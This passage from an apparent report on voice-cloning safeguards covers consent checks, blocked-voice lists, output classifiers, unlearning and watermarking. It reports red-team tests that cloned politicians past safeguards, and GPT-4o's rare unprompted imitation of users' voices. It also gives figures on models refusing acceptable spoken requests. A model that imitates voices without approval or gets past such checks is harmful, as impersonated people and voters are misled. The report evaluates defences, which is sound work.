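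Review can also fail. A reviewer may accept a forged contract, or an employee of an approved company may later upload a voice that the contract doesn't cover. Review is slow and expensive, and no provider has published how often its reviewers make mistakes. It works best alongside a voice check, as at OpenAI, where even approved customers must supply the consent phrase.

The provider could check a public figure's consent by calling the person's office on a number it has found independently, as the FBI advises recipients of suspicious messages to do. A call to a senator's press office would take a few minutes.

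### Biometric privacy

A speaker embedding that can identify someone may count as biometric data. In Illinois, people can sue a company that collects such data without their informed written consent, and European law gives the data special protection, as ConductAtlas notes in an analysis of Descript's terms. xAI offers custom voices only in the United States and excludes Illinois. It doesn't say why, but the most likely reason for excluding Illinois is the state's biometric law.

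PatientDesk AI asks speakers for separate consent to the voice comparison. It computes embeddings in memory without storing them and deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. Speechify keeps the consent recording as evidence. Deleting recordings limits the damage from a data breach but leaves the provider with less evidence if a speaker later denies having agreed.

Asking the speaker for consent to the comparison doesn't fully solve the legal problem. When an impostor uploads a stranger's voice, the provider has to analyze it without the stranger's consent to discover that it belongs to someone else. Descript avoids this by cloning directly from the consent recording, which requires no comparison.

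### People who cannot read the phrase

Some people who have a right to a clone can't complete the check. Descript won't clone the voice of anyone who can't record its statement, which must be in English even if the clone will speak another language. A person who stutters may have trouble with OpenAI's requirement to follow the script exactly. People who can't read might be able to repeat the phrase after someone else, but the provider would have to design the check to allow this.

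xAI advertises custom voices for people who have lost the ability to speak, yet it also rules out cloning from old recordings and requires a spoken passphrase. As described, its service can help people who record themselves before they lose their speech, but not those who have already lost it. Jennifer Wexton, the congresswoman whose clone ElevenLabs made from her earlier speeches, would have been in the second group.

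ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification* describes how customers in such cases can submit documents to verify a professional clone. Every provider with a live check needs a similar alternative. Impostors will try it too, so it should be at least as hard to pass as the check it replaces.

### Agents and estates

Public figures often leave licensing to an agent, but the stricter consent checks don't suit this arrangement. ElevenLabs doesn't let customers make a professional clone of somebody else's voice, even with that person's consent. Speechify's new check doesn't accept permission passed on by somebody else. Under either rule, a film star's agent can negotiate the contract, but the star still has to record audio personally.

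Asking a living star to read one sentence is reasonable, since it takes less time than signing the contract. Descript's approach is more convenient because the star can record the statement anywhere and the agent can submit it, but the provider then has to trust a file from an intermediary. The provider could reduce that risk by sending the star a new sentence, using contact details it has confirmed independently, and requiring the star to read it live.

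An estate can't provide a recording of a dead speaker reading a consent statement. Descript refuses to clone dead people's voices, which is the simplest rule to enforce. A provider that accepts an estate's proof of authority should handle these cases outside its automated process.

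## Screening uploads for the voices of known people

Consent checks apply the same test to every voice. A blocked-voice list adds a barrier for people whom impostors are likely to choose.

### How the matching works

The provider collects recordings of everyone on the list and stores a speaker embedding for each person. When a customer uploads a reference recording, the software computes its embedding, compares it with every stored one and keeps the highest similarity score. If that score is above the threshold, the provider refuses the upload or passes it to a reviewer. Banks use the same method to spot known fraudsters who phone them.

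In *VoxWatch*, Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023) tested the method on interview recordings of 1,211 celebrities. Once the software had correctly detected a listed speaker, it could identify the right person more than 99% of the time. Deciding whether a voice belonged to anyone on the list was harder. Longer recordings helped, but the gains were small beyond about 30 seconds. A provider therefore has a reason to ask for 30 seconds of speech even if its model can clone a voice from three.

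The choice of stored recordings matters too, because a person's voice varies. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* cites an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues in which ten voice actors each performed five characters. The equal error rate was 2.6% when both recordings were in the same style and 25.1% when the styles differed. Few politicians have an actor's range, but a recording of a senator shouting at a rally may still match poorly with a quiet studio interview, so the provider should store several recordings of each person.

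### False matches on a long list

A simple formula shows how quickly false matches grow with the length of the list. If p is the chance that two different people's voices match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent upload matches at least one of N listed people is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

In a hypothetical example, a provider lists 5,000 people and receives 100,000 uploads, 100 of which contain the voice of someone on the list. The software catches 95 of those 100.

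| | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of innocent uploads that match someone | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Innocent uploads flagged | About 4,900 | About 500 |
| Listed voices caught | 95 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.9% | 16% |

At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, about 98% of the flags are wrong. At one in a million, five out of six are wrong. The provider can't reach the lower rate just by raising the threshold, because it would then catch fewer than 95 of the listed voices. It needs a better model or better recordings. Alternatively, it could cut the list to 500 names, which would reduce false flags about as much as a tenfold lower false match rate.

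The measured rates suggest that the first column is optimistic. With the threshold set to miss 5% of listed speakers, as in the example, a publicly available model wrongly flagged 2.4% of outsiders with a list of 50 people and 16.1% with a list of 500. Peri and colleagues built a stronger model that wrongly flagged only 2.9% with a list of 1,210, after they corrected its scores for factors such as background noise.

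That last figure equals roughly one false match per 40,000 comparisons. With a list of 5,000 names, the formula implies that about 11% of innocent uploads would be flagged. The true rate would probably be lower, because the formula overstates how fast errors grow in the smaller test (it gives 22% at 500 names, against a measured 16.1%) and because most uploads are longer than the five-second test clips. But a provider that expected to flag fewer than one in 20 innocent uploads would need evidence from its own service.

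A provider can also cap the rate of false flags and accept more misses. When the public model could flag only 0.5% of speakers who were not on the list, it missed 10.1% of the speakers on the list of 50 and 21.1% of those on the list of 500.

Because so many flags are wrong, the provider's response to a match matters as much as the threshold. If a reviewer spent three minutes on each flag in the first column, 100,000 uploads would need about 250 hours of work. The provider could reduce this work by first asking flagged customers to read a new sentence live, which most people cloning their own voice can do in under a minute. Staff would then review only the customers who failed or who claimed to be the listed person. This step helps less if the provider already requires a live reading from everyone.

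### Who runs such a list

ElevenLabs has described its No-Go Voices list more broadly each time:

| Date | Coverage according to ElevenLabs |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Candidates in presidential and prime ministerial elections, starting with the United States and Britain |
| Autumn 2024 | Hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities |
| October 2026 | "High-risk individuals", including public officials, candidates, celebrities and other widely recognized people |

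When it announced the list, ElevenLabs promised to extend it to other languages and elections. In its 2026 account, the company says it decides whom to add using news events, user reports, its own monitoring and outside intelligence. None of the three descriptions includes the names, the threshold or an error rate, and the latest doesn't give the list's size either. Outsiders can't tell whether the list itself has grown along with its description since 2024.

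No other large cloning service appears to have announced a comparable list. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) argued that any broad release of voice cloning should come with a list that prevents voices "too similar to prominent figures". OpenAI was then testing a cloning model with a few partners. The post was advice to the industry and doesn't show that OpenAI screens the custom voices it now sells.

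Providers no longer have to build a list themselves, because Hive, which sells content moderation software, offers one covering more than 500 public figures. According to Hive's *Introducing Celebrity Voice Detection Model*, a customer submits audio and receives the names of possible matches, a confidence score for each, and a category such as politics, music or sports. A provider could use the categories to send every political match to a reviewer and request a live reading for the others. The announcement gives no error rates, so a buyer would have to measure them.

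Hive also markets the service for checking generated clips before publication. Generated clips are harder to check than uploads because a clone's embedding can differ from the real voice's. In the study of Japanese voice actors, a general-purpose encoder using a threshold chosen for real recordings missed 32% of the clones that one system made of listed actors.

### The tests of 2024

The first published test of No-Go Voices came within weeks of its launch. By March 11, 2024, reporters had used ElevenLabs to clone Biden's voice despite the block, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*. They also cloned Taylor Swift's voice. An account with cloning cost $1 a month at the introductory price. The test showed that a determined user could get around the block, but it gave no failure rate.

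The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse and disinformation, ran a larger test that May. Its researchers chose the six public voice-cloning tools with the most web traffic and eight politicians: Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Donald Trump, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer, Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner. For each politician, they took about two minutes of speech from a single public video. They then tried to make each voice say five false statements, about poor health, misused campaign money, bomb threats at polling stations, rigged vote counting and lying to voters.

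That made 40 attempts per tool and 240 in all. An attempt counted as a safety failure if at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people. These are the results in Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024):

| Tool | Convincing clips | Blocked | Unconvincing clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
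| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| All six | 193 (80%) | 25 (10%) | 22 (9%) |

All 25 blocked attempts were at ElevenLabs. Descript, Invideo AI and Veed required a recording of a set statement, but the researchers got past this check at all three. Veed scored lower because its imitations were poor, not because a safeguard worked, and such protection disappears as models improve. Invideo AI at first refused the bomb threat for two of the politicians, but the researchers obtained those clips too. Invideo AI also expanded a one-sentence prompt about bomb threats into a minute-long speech in Biden's voice.

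ElevenLabs blocked the voices of all five American and British politicians in the test and none of the three from the European Union, which produced 14 failures in 40 attempts. The five statements tried with each voice made no difference to a check on the voice, so the test of the list had only eight data points. The overall failure rate of about one third therefore depends on the choice of politicians. It would have been zero with only Americans and Britons, and close to 100% with only EU politicians.

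The pattern closely follows the scope that ElevenLabs had announced three months earlier. The failures therefore seem to come from names missing from the list rather than from bad matching. ElevenLabs' written policy at the time banned non-satirical impersonation of elected officials, which covered Macron, but the software enforced the ban only for people on the list.

Reporters cloned Biden's voice in their March test, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate could not clone it in May. ElevenLabs may have fixed the weakness in between. Or the list may have always stopped ordinary attempts and failed only against someone looking for a way around it, in which case it would still be useful against people like the magician in New Orleans.

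### What has happened since

Both tests are more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated either on No-Go Voices. Consumer Reports' 2025 study didn't test the list. The best current evidence therefore comes from a test run when the list covered mainly American and British politicians, although its provider now says it covers officials, candidates and celebrities.

The Consumer Federation of America came closest to repeating the test in 2026, when it cloned Biden's voice with Speechify, a tool that had failed all 40 attempts in 2024. Speechify asked the testers to tick a box confirming that the voice did not belong to a celebrity or political figure. This self-attestation is even less useful than self-attestation of consent, because the provider could check the answer against its own list of public figures.

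The federation also found that Speechify offered a voice called "Mr. President", which its blog had promoted as a Barack Obama voice simulator. The testers found no sign that Obama had agreed to this. Screening uploads doesn't catch voices that the provider already offers, so a provider should screen its preset voices in the same way.

A proper repeat of the two 2024 tests would count voices instead of clips and include people at different levels of fame, from presidents to city council candidates. It would also include the voices of consenting people who sound like someone famous, because neither test measured how often ElevenLabs rejected legitimate customers.

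### People the list misses

A list of a few hundred names can't go far beyond national politics and entertainment. A mayoral candidate is easier to impersonate unnoticed than a president, because fewer reporters are checking and a quick denial is less likely. But listing every such person would increase false matches. With 100,000 names and a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, about 9.5% of innocent uploads would match someone on the list.

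A provider could reduce false flags by comparing most uploads with a core list of national figures and adding local candidates only for customers in the same country. This would miss fakes of local candidates made abroad, but many such fakes presumably come from local rivals. The provider could also require a closer match for local candidates, which would further reduce false flags but miss more fakes.

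Screening can miss speakers of less-served languages for two reasons. The provider may not follow their country's politics closely enough to add them to the list, and the encoder may be worse at telling their voices apart. On recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, an encoder trained mostly on English-language celebrity interviews picked the wrong actor 13.3% of the time. A model with the same architecture, trained on Japanese voice actors, was wrong 2.7% of the time. The training data differed in both language and type of voice, so language may explain only part of the gap. Still, a threshold tested on American speakers may not work for Japanese or Kenyan speakers.

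People can also become prominent before a provider adds them to its list. A provider that reviewed its list only once per election might have added Michal Šimečka after both fakes of his voice had spread. Providers can usually find enough public audio to add someone, because listing a voice takes little more audio than cloning it.

Adding a person to the blocklist protects them only against new uploads, unless the provider also searches the clones its customers have already made. Without that search, a forger who cloned a candidate's voice in January could still use it after the provider added the candidate to the list in June. The search takes little computation if the provider keeps an embedding of each clone. ElevenLabs says on its help page that banned voices "are blocked and are no longer usable", which suggests that it disables existing clones too, though it doesn't describe a search.

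ElevenLabs offers to help voice owners claim their rights, but someone who is not on the list has to find the misuse first, and by then the clip may have circulated for days.

### Soundalikes and appeals

False matches affect some customers more than others. A man who sounds like a well-known senator will probably match every time he uploads his own voice. False matches may also be more common in some groups. In the study of voice actors, there was a fourfold gap in errors between men and women with the general-purpose encoder, but the gap disappeared with the encoder trained on Japanese actors.

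Professional impressionists are a harder case because the resemblance is deliberate. An impressionist can pass any consent check because the voice is her own, but a clone of her Trump impression may be as misleading as a clone of Trump's voice. The fairest solution is for the provider to let her clone her natural voice but refuse recordings in which she imitates someone on the list.

Listening is not enough to settle a disputed match. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor* also describes a preliminary experiment by Hayashi and colleagues with 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, a performer who streams as an animated character. When they heard the VTuber's voice paired with a different person's, 56% judged the two to be the same speaker, although the software clearly distinguished them. The experiment used one performer and one trial per condition, so it only gives reason for caution. Reviewers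 should give more weight to evidence of who the customer is, such as an identity document and a live reading, than to how the voice sounds.

For the same reason, the provider should not punish a customer for a match alone. In 2024 ElevenLabs said it took enforcement action against users who tried to generate blocked voices. In the example with 5,000 names, about 49 of every 50 flagged uploads are innocent, so a provider that banned accounts automatically would mostly ban people who merely sound like someone on the list. Matches to several politicians are much stronger evidence of misuse, because very few people sound like all of them.

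ElevenLabs' help page on No-Go Voices lists warnings, removal of voices and account bans, but no way to challenge a match. The company's manual verification for professional clones might serve as an appeal, although ElevenLabs offers it to people who have failed the consent check. A useful appeal would have a deadline and a person able to overrule the software, and it would record an exception so that the customer didn't have to appeal again with the next upload.

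Deciding whether to tell the customer which name matched is harder. An honest customer can answer the accusation better if he knows the name, but a forger can use it to learn who is on the list. A reasonable compromise would be to name the match only after the customer has proved his identity.

### Storing the voices of people who never agreed

To refuse clones of a politician's voice, a provider has to hold data that can identify that voice, usually without asking the politician. Privacy advocates can fairly object that this is the same kind of biometric collection that consent rules are meant to prevent. Somebody with the voiceprints could also use them to search for those people in leaked calls or anonymous interviews. Peri and colleagues mention border security among the uses of speaker recognition technology.

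Asking people to enroll would answer the objection. YouTube does this with its tool for finding AI copies of creators. Participants submit a government ID and a short video selfie, according to Biometric Update, though as of October 2025 the tool looked only for faces, not voices. Enrollment gives the provider a verified identity and someone to contact about a match. But it leaves out anyone who hasn't heard of the service, which would have included most victims of political fakes so far. A politician would also have to enroll separately with every cloning company unless the companies shared a registry.

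Providers have strong reasons to add the voices of national officials and candidates to a screening list without their permission. Their recordings are already public, a fake can harm voters as well as the person imitated, and a thief who stole a voice embedding would learn little more from it than from a video of a speech. These reasons are weaker for people with less public power, and a provider should list private individuals only when they ask. Biometric privacy laws in Illinois and Europe may not allow a provider to list even officials without permission.

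Providers can reduce the risk by using the embeddings only to screen for clones, not sharing them with other teams or customers, and deleting them once a person has left public life and the threat has passed. They should also let people ask whether they are on the list and leave it. A politician who leaves the list loses the protection of screening, but the consent rule still applies to anyone who tries to clone the voice.

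## Keeping a model from producing an unapproved voice

People who talk to a conversational speech model usually pick a preset voice and upload nothing, so there is no reference recording to check for consent or compare against a list of blocked voices. The model may still be able to answer in a voice that nobody approved.

A model can pick up an unapproved voice from the user's own speech. Early voice assistants used separate programs to listen and speak, and the one that spoke received only text, so it had no access to the user's voice. Newer models process the sound directly. *Moshi*, for example, uses an encoder trained to reconstruct speech faithfully, and its tokens keep rich information about the speaker, according to *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026). An encoder built for speech recognition keeps less of this information because it is trained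 mainly to capture the words. Using one would presumably make the model less likely to copy the user's voice, though the paper is about privacy, not copying.

A model might also learn an unapproved voice from its training data. *NAMESAKES* (2026) shows that image models often reproduce a celebrity's face accurately from the name alone, but generate a plausible made-up face for an unfamiliar name. A speech model trained on many hours of a president's speeches might likewise reproduce the president's voice from the name alone.

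Providers therefore have to control what the model produces. They can do this in four layers:

| Layer | What it can stop | What it misses | Delay | Wrongful blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on preset voices | Most departures from the chosen voice | Occasional lapses | None | Little or none |
| Name filter | Requests for a named person's voice | Requests that name nobody | Short, before the model answers | Harmless requests that mention the person |
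| Output voice classifier | Speech in any voice except the approved one | An approved voice that resembles somebody | Enough speech to judge the voice | Conversations cut off by false alarms |
| Moderation of the words | Forbidden statements in any voice | Ordinary words in a copied voice | Transcription and a check of each sentence | Acceptable statements on sensitive subjects |

### Training the model to keep to one voice

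The best-documented example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which handles text, images and sound in a single neural network. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the developer's instructions to the model include a sample of the preset voice, and that OpenAI trained the model on example answers in that voice. In effect, the model clones an approved voice in every conversation, and the training teaches it not to copy the other voices it receives.

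This adds no delay, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use an approved voice. During testing, OpenAI saw rare cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice, though it didn't publish how many. A filter on users' requests would not have caught these cases, because the users hadn't asked for an imitation.

A voice can also change gradually during a long conversation. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) describes how to measure this by comparing speaker embeddings of the model's later speech with those of its first minute. A provider could run the same test on its own model in long conversations, since short ones would miss slow changes.

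### Filtering requests that name a person

A name filter blocks requests such as "answer in the president's voice" before the model produces any sound. This is quick for typed requests, but in a spoken conversation the provider first has to transcribe what the user said, and speech recognition may get an unusual name wrong.

The filter has to distinguish requests for a politician's voice from requests that only mention the politician, such as one for a summary of a senator's speech. It misses requests that identify the person without a name, and it can't catch the accidental copying that OpenAI observed.

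Providers could narrow the filter by testing which names make a speech model produce a recognizable imitation. *NAMESAKES* supports a similar test for image models. It pairs each of 1,269 public figures with a photograph and a measure of their fame, so that auditors can test whose faces a model has memorized. A provider could strictly filter the names that produce an imitation and leave the others to the output voice classifier.

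### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

OpenAI's Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, shows how much a written rule can differ from what the software enforces. In the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published at launch on September 30, OpenAI said it would not support text-to-video generation of public figures and would block videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature for sharing their likeness. Software checked each prompt before generation, then the video frames and a transcript of the audio.

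TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that users still made deepfakes of Bryan Cranston during Sora 2's invitation-only launch. Cranston told the actors' union SAG-AFTRA that both his appearance and his voice had been used without his permission, according to *OpenAI promises stronger protection on Sora 2 after Bryan Cranston complains* (Combs, 2025). The union's October 20 statement said OpenAI regretted "these unintentional generations". OpenAI tightened its controls and promised to answer complaints "expeditiously", according to MacRumors.

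The public accounts don't explain which control failed. OpenAI had asked outside testers to examine the use of people's likenesses, and it adjusted its prompt filters and blocklists after the tests. It published scores for six categories, including violence, self-harm and political persuasion, and the safeguards stopped at least 95% of the unsafe test videos in each. One category covers sexual content that uses a real person's likeness, but none covers an ordinary video of a celebrity who never agreed to appear, so the scores don't measure the problem Cranston found.

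The voice was especially poorly protected, because a transcript of a fake Cranston is identical to one of an unknown actor speaking the same lines, and OpenAI listed no check that compared the generated voice with real people's voices. If a request passed the prompt filter, only the picture could have revealed whom the video imitated.

In *Creating with Sora safely*, a later policy page, OpenAI still promised only to "take measures to block depictions of public figures" who had not opted in. OpenAI does not appear to have published a test of the improved controls. According to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on April 26, 2026, so outsiders can no longer test the controls there.

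### Checking the voice while the model speaks

For GPT-4o, OpenAI built an output voice classifier that runs while the model is speaking and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset.

Checking that a model's output matches its approved voice is easier than screening uploads against a list of blocked voices. The classifier compares the output only with the approved voice, so it can catch an imitation of an unknown candidate or a private citizen as readily as one of a president. Protecting more people also doesn't increase the number of false matches. But the check offers no protection when the approved voice resembles a real person's, which was Scarlett Johansson's complaint about the preset voice Sky.

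OpenAI published two figures for the classifier. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real departures from the preset voice that it caught:

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 100% |
| Other languages | 95% | 100% |

The test included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the user's prompt, and various human recordings. OpenAI did not state the number of samples, so the perfect recall is hard to interpret. The classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 6% if it caught all of 50 departures, but only about 0.1% if it caught all of 3,000. The recall figure also covers only "meaningful" departures, a term OpenAI did not define, and OpenAI did not report whether any of the human recordings were of public figures.

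The precision figure is even harder to apply to real use, because it depends on how many normal conversations the test contained. Suppose the test had 1,000 departures, all of which the classifier caught. A precision of 96% then means about 42 false alarms. The table shows what this would imply for a million real conversations if 100 of them contained a departure:

| | Test with 1,000 normal conversations | Test with 100,000 normal conversations |
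|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 4.2% | 0.04% |
| Real conversations wrongly cut off | About 42,000 | About 420 |
| Real departures caught | 100 | 100 |
| Share of real alarms that are correct | 0.2% | 19% |

OpenAI is unlikely to have released a product that disconnected one in 24 users, so the first column is probably far too pessimistic. But both columns are consistent with the published precision, and in both, most alarms in real use are false. To inform outsiders, a provider should publish the false alarm rate per hour of normal conversation.

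OpenAI acknowledged that its system disconnected more conversations than necessary when users spoke languages other than English. The system's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 96% in English and 95% in other languages. If both tests had the same mix of samples, that difference means about a quarter more false alarms in other languages, with no added protection against unapproved voices.

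### How much time a live check has

GPT-4o answers in about a third of a second on average, so holding back several seconds of sound for a check would disrupt the conversation. Some systems, however, generate speech faster than they play it. In tests for *InteractionBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and Google's Gemini Live had delivered three seconds of audio by the time they were 0.4 to 0.8 seconds into their spoken replies. A provider could use that lead of more than two seconds to check the voice and, if it isn't approved, discard the audio that hasn't played yet.

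The same tests found that sound from GPT-Live arrives in real time. Unless OpenAI holds some of it back on its servers, the user will hear the beginning of an unapproved voice before any check can stop it. This weakness is tolerable for voice cloning because a forger needs at least a full sentence, and the check can end the conversation before then.

Short replies are a bigger problem. GPT-Live says things like "mhmm" while the user is talking, and a sound that short is little evidence of whose voice it is. A classifier would probably need to combine several replies to classify the voice reliably.

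### Moderating the words

The last layer checks the words the model speaks, regardless of the voice. For GPT-4o, OpenAI transcribed both sides of the conversation, ran its existing text moderation on the transcripts, and blocked the output in certain high-severity categories. This can stop a threat or an instruction for a crime, but not a sentence that is harmless in a preset voice and damaging in a senator's. Much of the New Hampshire robocall consisted of such sentences.

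The check takes little time. The text moderation program in *SentGuard* (2026) checks a sentence in 36 milliseconds. The average answer in the paper's tests has 16 sentences or fragments, so pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds in total. If the program checks one sentence while the model generates the next, the added delay falls to about 36 milliseconds, as long as each sentence takes longer to generate than to check. If checking takes longer than generating, the answer can come out only as fast as the checks, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains.

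Speech is harder to check because the program needs a transcript and can't judge a sentence until it has most of the words. If the model is speaking in real time, the user has already heard them by then. The provider can delay every sentence, which makes the conversation sluggish, or accept that the program will sometimes interrupt a forbidden statement only near the end. That could be too late for a false statement in a politician's voice, because the forger may already have the clip.

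The model's own refusals are a further protection, but developers can't assume that refusals learned from text will work in speech. OpenAI found that they carried over well in GPT-4o, which gave safe answers to 95% of the test requests in text and 93% in audio. However, it answered only 82% of the acceptable spoken requests and refused the rest. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that refusals carried over far less well for requests to reveal credentials, such as passwords. Google's Gemini 3 Pro leaked them in 23.9% of cases in text and in more than 81% in varied audio.

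The two tests don't contradict each other, because they cover different models and risks. OpenAI's test also used computer-generated speech, and its testers saw signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards. A provider that tests its impersonation rule only with typed requests could therefore badly overestimate how well the rule works in a phone call.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-Live

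In July 2026, OpenAI made GPT-Live the standard voice model in ChatGPT, where users choose from nine predefined voices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the model as "designed for conversation, not voice impersonation" and mentions safeguards against imitating a real person's voice, but doesn't explain how they work.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that internal and external testers tried to misuse the model with the surrounding safeguards switched off, starting with a version that had no safety training. They found the model's behavior on voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default", so OpenAI concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content and self-harm.

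This is encouraging because it suggests that GPT-Live depends less on a classifier than GPT-4o did. But "by default" could mean either that the model refused to imitate people or that it was unable to. If it was unable to, a more capable successor might succeed, so OpenAI would need to test again. The company did not publish how many attempts the testers made, which voices they tried or how many languages they used.

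The GPT-Live card also doesn't score impersonation separately or report how often the model imitates a voice. It compares the model with its predecessor in eight categories, including gore and illicit behavior. In one test, the share of safe answers about illicit behavior rose from 63% to 97%. The card gives no precision or recall for an output voice classifier, so the 2024 figures appear to be the latest that OpenAI has published.

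The finding may not apply to companies that build products on GPT-Live. When OpenAI published the card, the model was available only in ChatGPT. Eligible customers can now give it a custom voice, so an output voice classifier would have to accept any voice that had passed the consent check.

### Removing the ability to imitate chosen people

All four layers leave the model able to imitate anyone. Speaker unlearning is meant to alter the model so that it can't copy certain people, even when given a recording of them. Researchers have tested it on text-to-speech models that clone from a short recording, but not on conversational models.

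Deleting a person's recordings from the training data isn't enough to stop a model from copying their voice, because these models can copy voices they weren't trained on. Kim, Kim and colleagues confirmed this in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) by retraining a model called VoiceBox without the recordings of ten speakers. Its imitations of those speakers were almost as close as before, with average similarity falling from 0.708 to 0.687.

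The researchers' own method uses the original model as a teacher. VoiceBox reads a text in a random voice when it is given no reference recording. The researchers trained a copy to produce such a random voice whenever it received a recording of one of the ten speakers, and to go on imitating everyone else. Similarity to the ten, as measured by software, fell to 0.169. For comparison, real recordings of two different people averaged 0.09, and two recordings of the same person averaged 0.66. A panel of 25 listeners rated similarity to the ten speakers at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44.

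Cloning of other voices got slightly worse, with similarity falling from 0.649 to 0.631 and the share of wrong words rising from 2.1% to 2.5%. Among these voices, the model cloned people who sounded like a forgotten speaker about as well as everyone else, whereas a blocked-voice list tends to reject soundalikes.

Later studies were less encouraging. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, applied the same method to another model, F5-TTS, and found that it removed much less of the chosen voices and did more damage to the others. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, tried a related method on a third model, StyleTTS2, with up to 100 speakers. The similarity scores below are comparable only within a study, because the researchers used different models and recordings:

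| Study and method | People removed | Similarity to them, before and after | Similarity to other speakers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, retraining | 10 | 0.71 → 0.17 | 0.65 → 0.63 |
| Lee and colleagues, same method on F5-TTS | 10 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.68 → 0.55 |
| Lee and colleagues, no retraining | 10 | 0.66 → 0.48 | Unchanged |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, strongest method | 1 | 0.88 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
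| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, strongest method | 15 | 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, strongest method | 100 | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.87 → 0.78 |

With 100 people removed, the model still imitated them almost as well as it imitated everyone else. Lertpetchpun and colleagues think the removed voices crowd together, so training that pushes the output away from one pushes it toward another. Speech in the other speakers' voices also got worse, and its share of wrong words rose from 2.9% to 3.7%. Removing a single speaker worked, but the model then garbled more words when given that person's recording. The researchers did not run a listening test or check whether someone could restore the model's ability to imitate the removed voices.

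They also tested a simple filter that swapped in another person's reference recording when the original matched a forgotten speaker. At the default threshold of a public speaker-verification model, similarity fell as much for other speakers as for the forgotten ones, so the filter was evidently replacing almost everyone's voice. A filter given each speaker's true identity protected the forgotten voices and left the others untouched. For a provider that runs the model on its own servers, improving speaker verification may therefore be more worthwhile than unlearning.

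Lee and colleagues propose a method that avoids retraining. While the model generates speech, their software measures how the model's internal activity differs from the average for other speakers and subtracts part of that difference. The method needs only one recording of the person and works about equally well for people who were not in the training data. But the software has to recognize that the recording belongs to someone who opted out, and a provider that can recognize the voice could refuse the request instead.

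Unlearning cannot yet replace a list of hundreds of names like ElevenLabs'. Retraining is also slow. When Lee and colleagues repeated the 2025 method, it took 430 hours on two graphics processors, and a provider would have to retrain as new candidates entered a race. The provider also can't easily make an exception for the voice's owner. If a provider had retrained its model not to produce Jennifer Wexton's voice, to protect her from impostors, she could not have used the model to address the House in that voice.

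## Watermarking generated speech

If a clone gets past the checks on consent, voice and text, a watermark added by the provider can still let someone with the matching detector establish that a particular company's model produced the audio. It doesn't stop anyone from making or playing a fake. Most of the political fakes described so far were made before the watermarks that might have identified them were introduced, because ElevenLabs began marking speech only in June 2026, and OpenAI began marking GPT-Live's speech at the end of July.

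### How AudioSeal marks speech

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) describe the best-documented design, AudioSeal, in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. It consists of two neural networks that they trained together. The generator takes finished speech and produces a second, much fainter waveform, which the provider adds to the first:

marked speech = original speech + watermark

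The detector then estimates, for each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio, the probability that the watermark is present.

Training penalizes the generator for making the watermark noticeable. This penalty compares the loudness of the watermark with that of the speech in each short stretch of time and each band of frequencies, because people don't hear a faint sound underneath a louder one of similar pitch. Training also penalizes the generator for the detector's mistakes, which keeps the watermark from becoming too faint to detect.

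The software alters each training clip before passing it to the detector. It picks five tenth-of-a-second stretches in each one-second clip and usually replaces the marked speech there with the unmarked original, silence or a different recording, which teaches the detector where a watermark starts and stops. The software then applies a distortion, such as an echo, background noise or a filter that removes some frequencies, and it more often picks the distortions that cause the most errors. Listeners gave the marked speech an average quality score of 77 out of 100, compared with 80 for untouched recordings.

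Finding the watermark in short stretches matters for political fakes, because a forger can insert one generated sentence into a genuine speech. When only one second of a ten-second clip carried the watermark, the stretch AudioSeal identified had an overlap score of 0.99 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. WavMark, an earlier system, scored 0.35. But a provider has to look at AudioSeal's scores for individual samples, because its default score for a whole clip is their average. One marked second in ten gives an average of about 0.1, far below the detection threshold of 0.5.

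AudioSeal can also embed a 16-bit message that identifies which version of a model made the audio, but this is less reliable than detecting the watermark. With 10,000 possible versions, AudioSeal detected the watermark and identified the right version for 56% of clips, averaged over various edits to the audio. It identified the wrong version for about 12% of the clips it detected. Sixteen bits also allow only 65,536 messages, and a large provider has more customers than that, so tracing a clip to an account depends on the provider's logs as well.

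### How many bits must match

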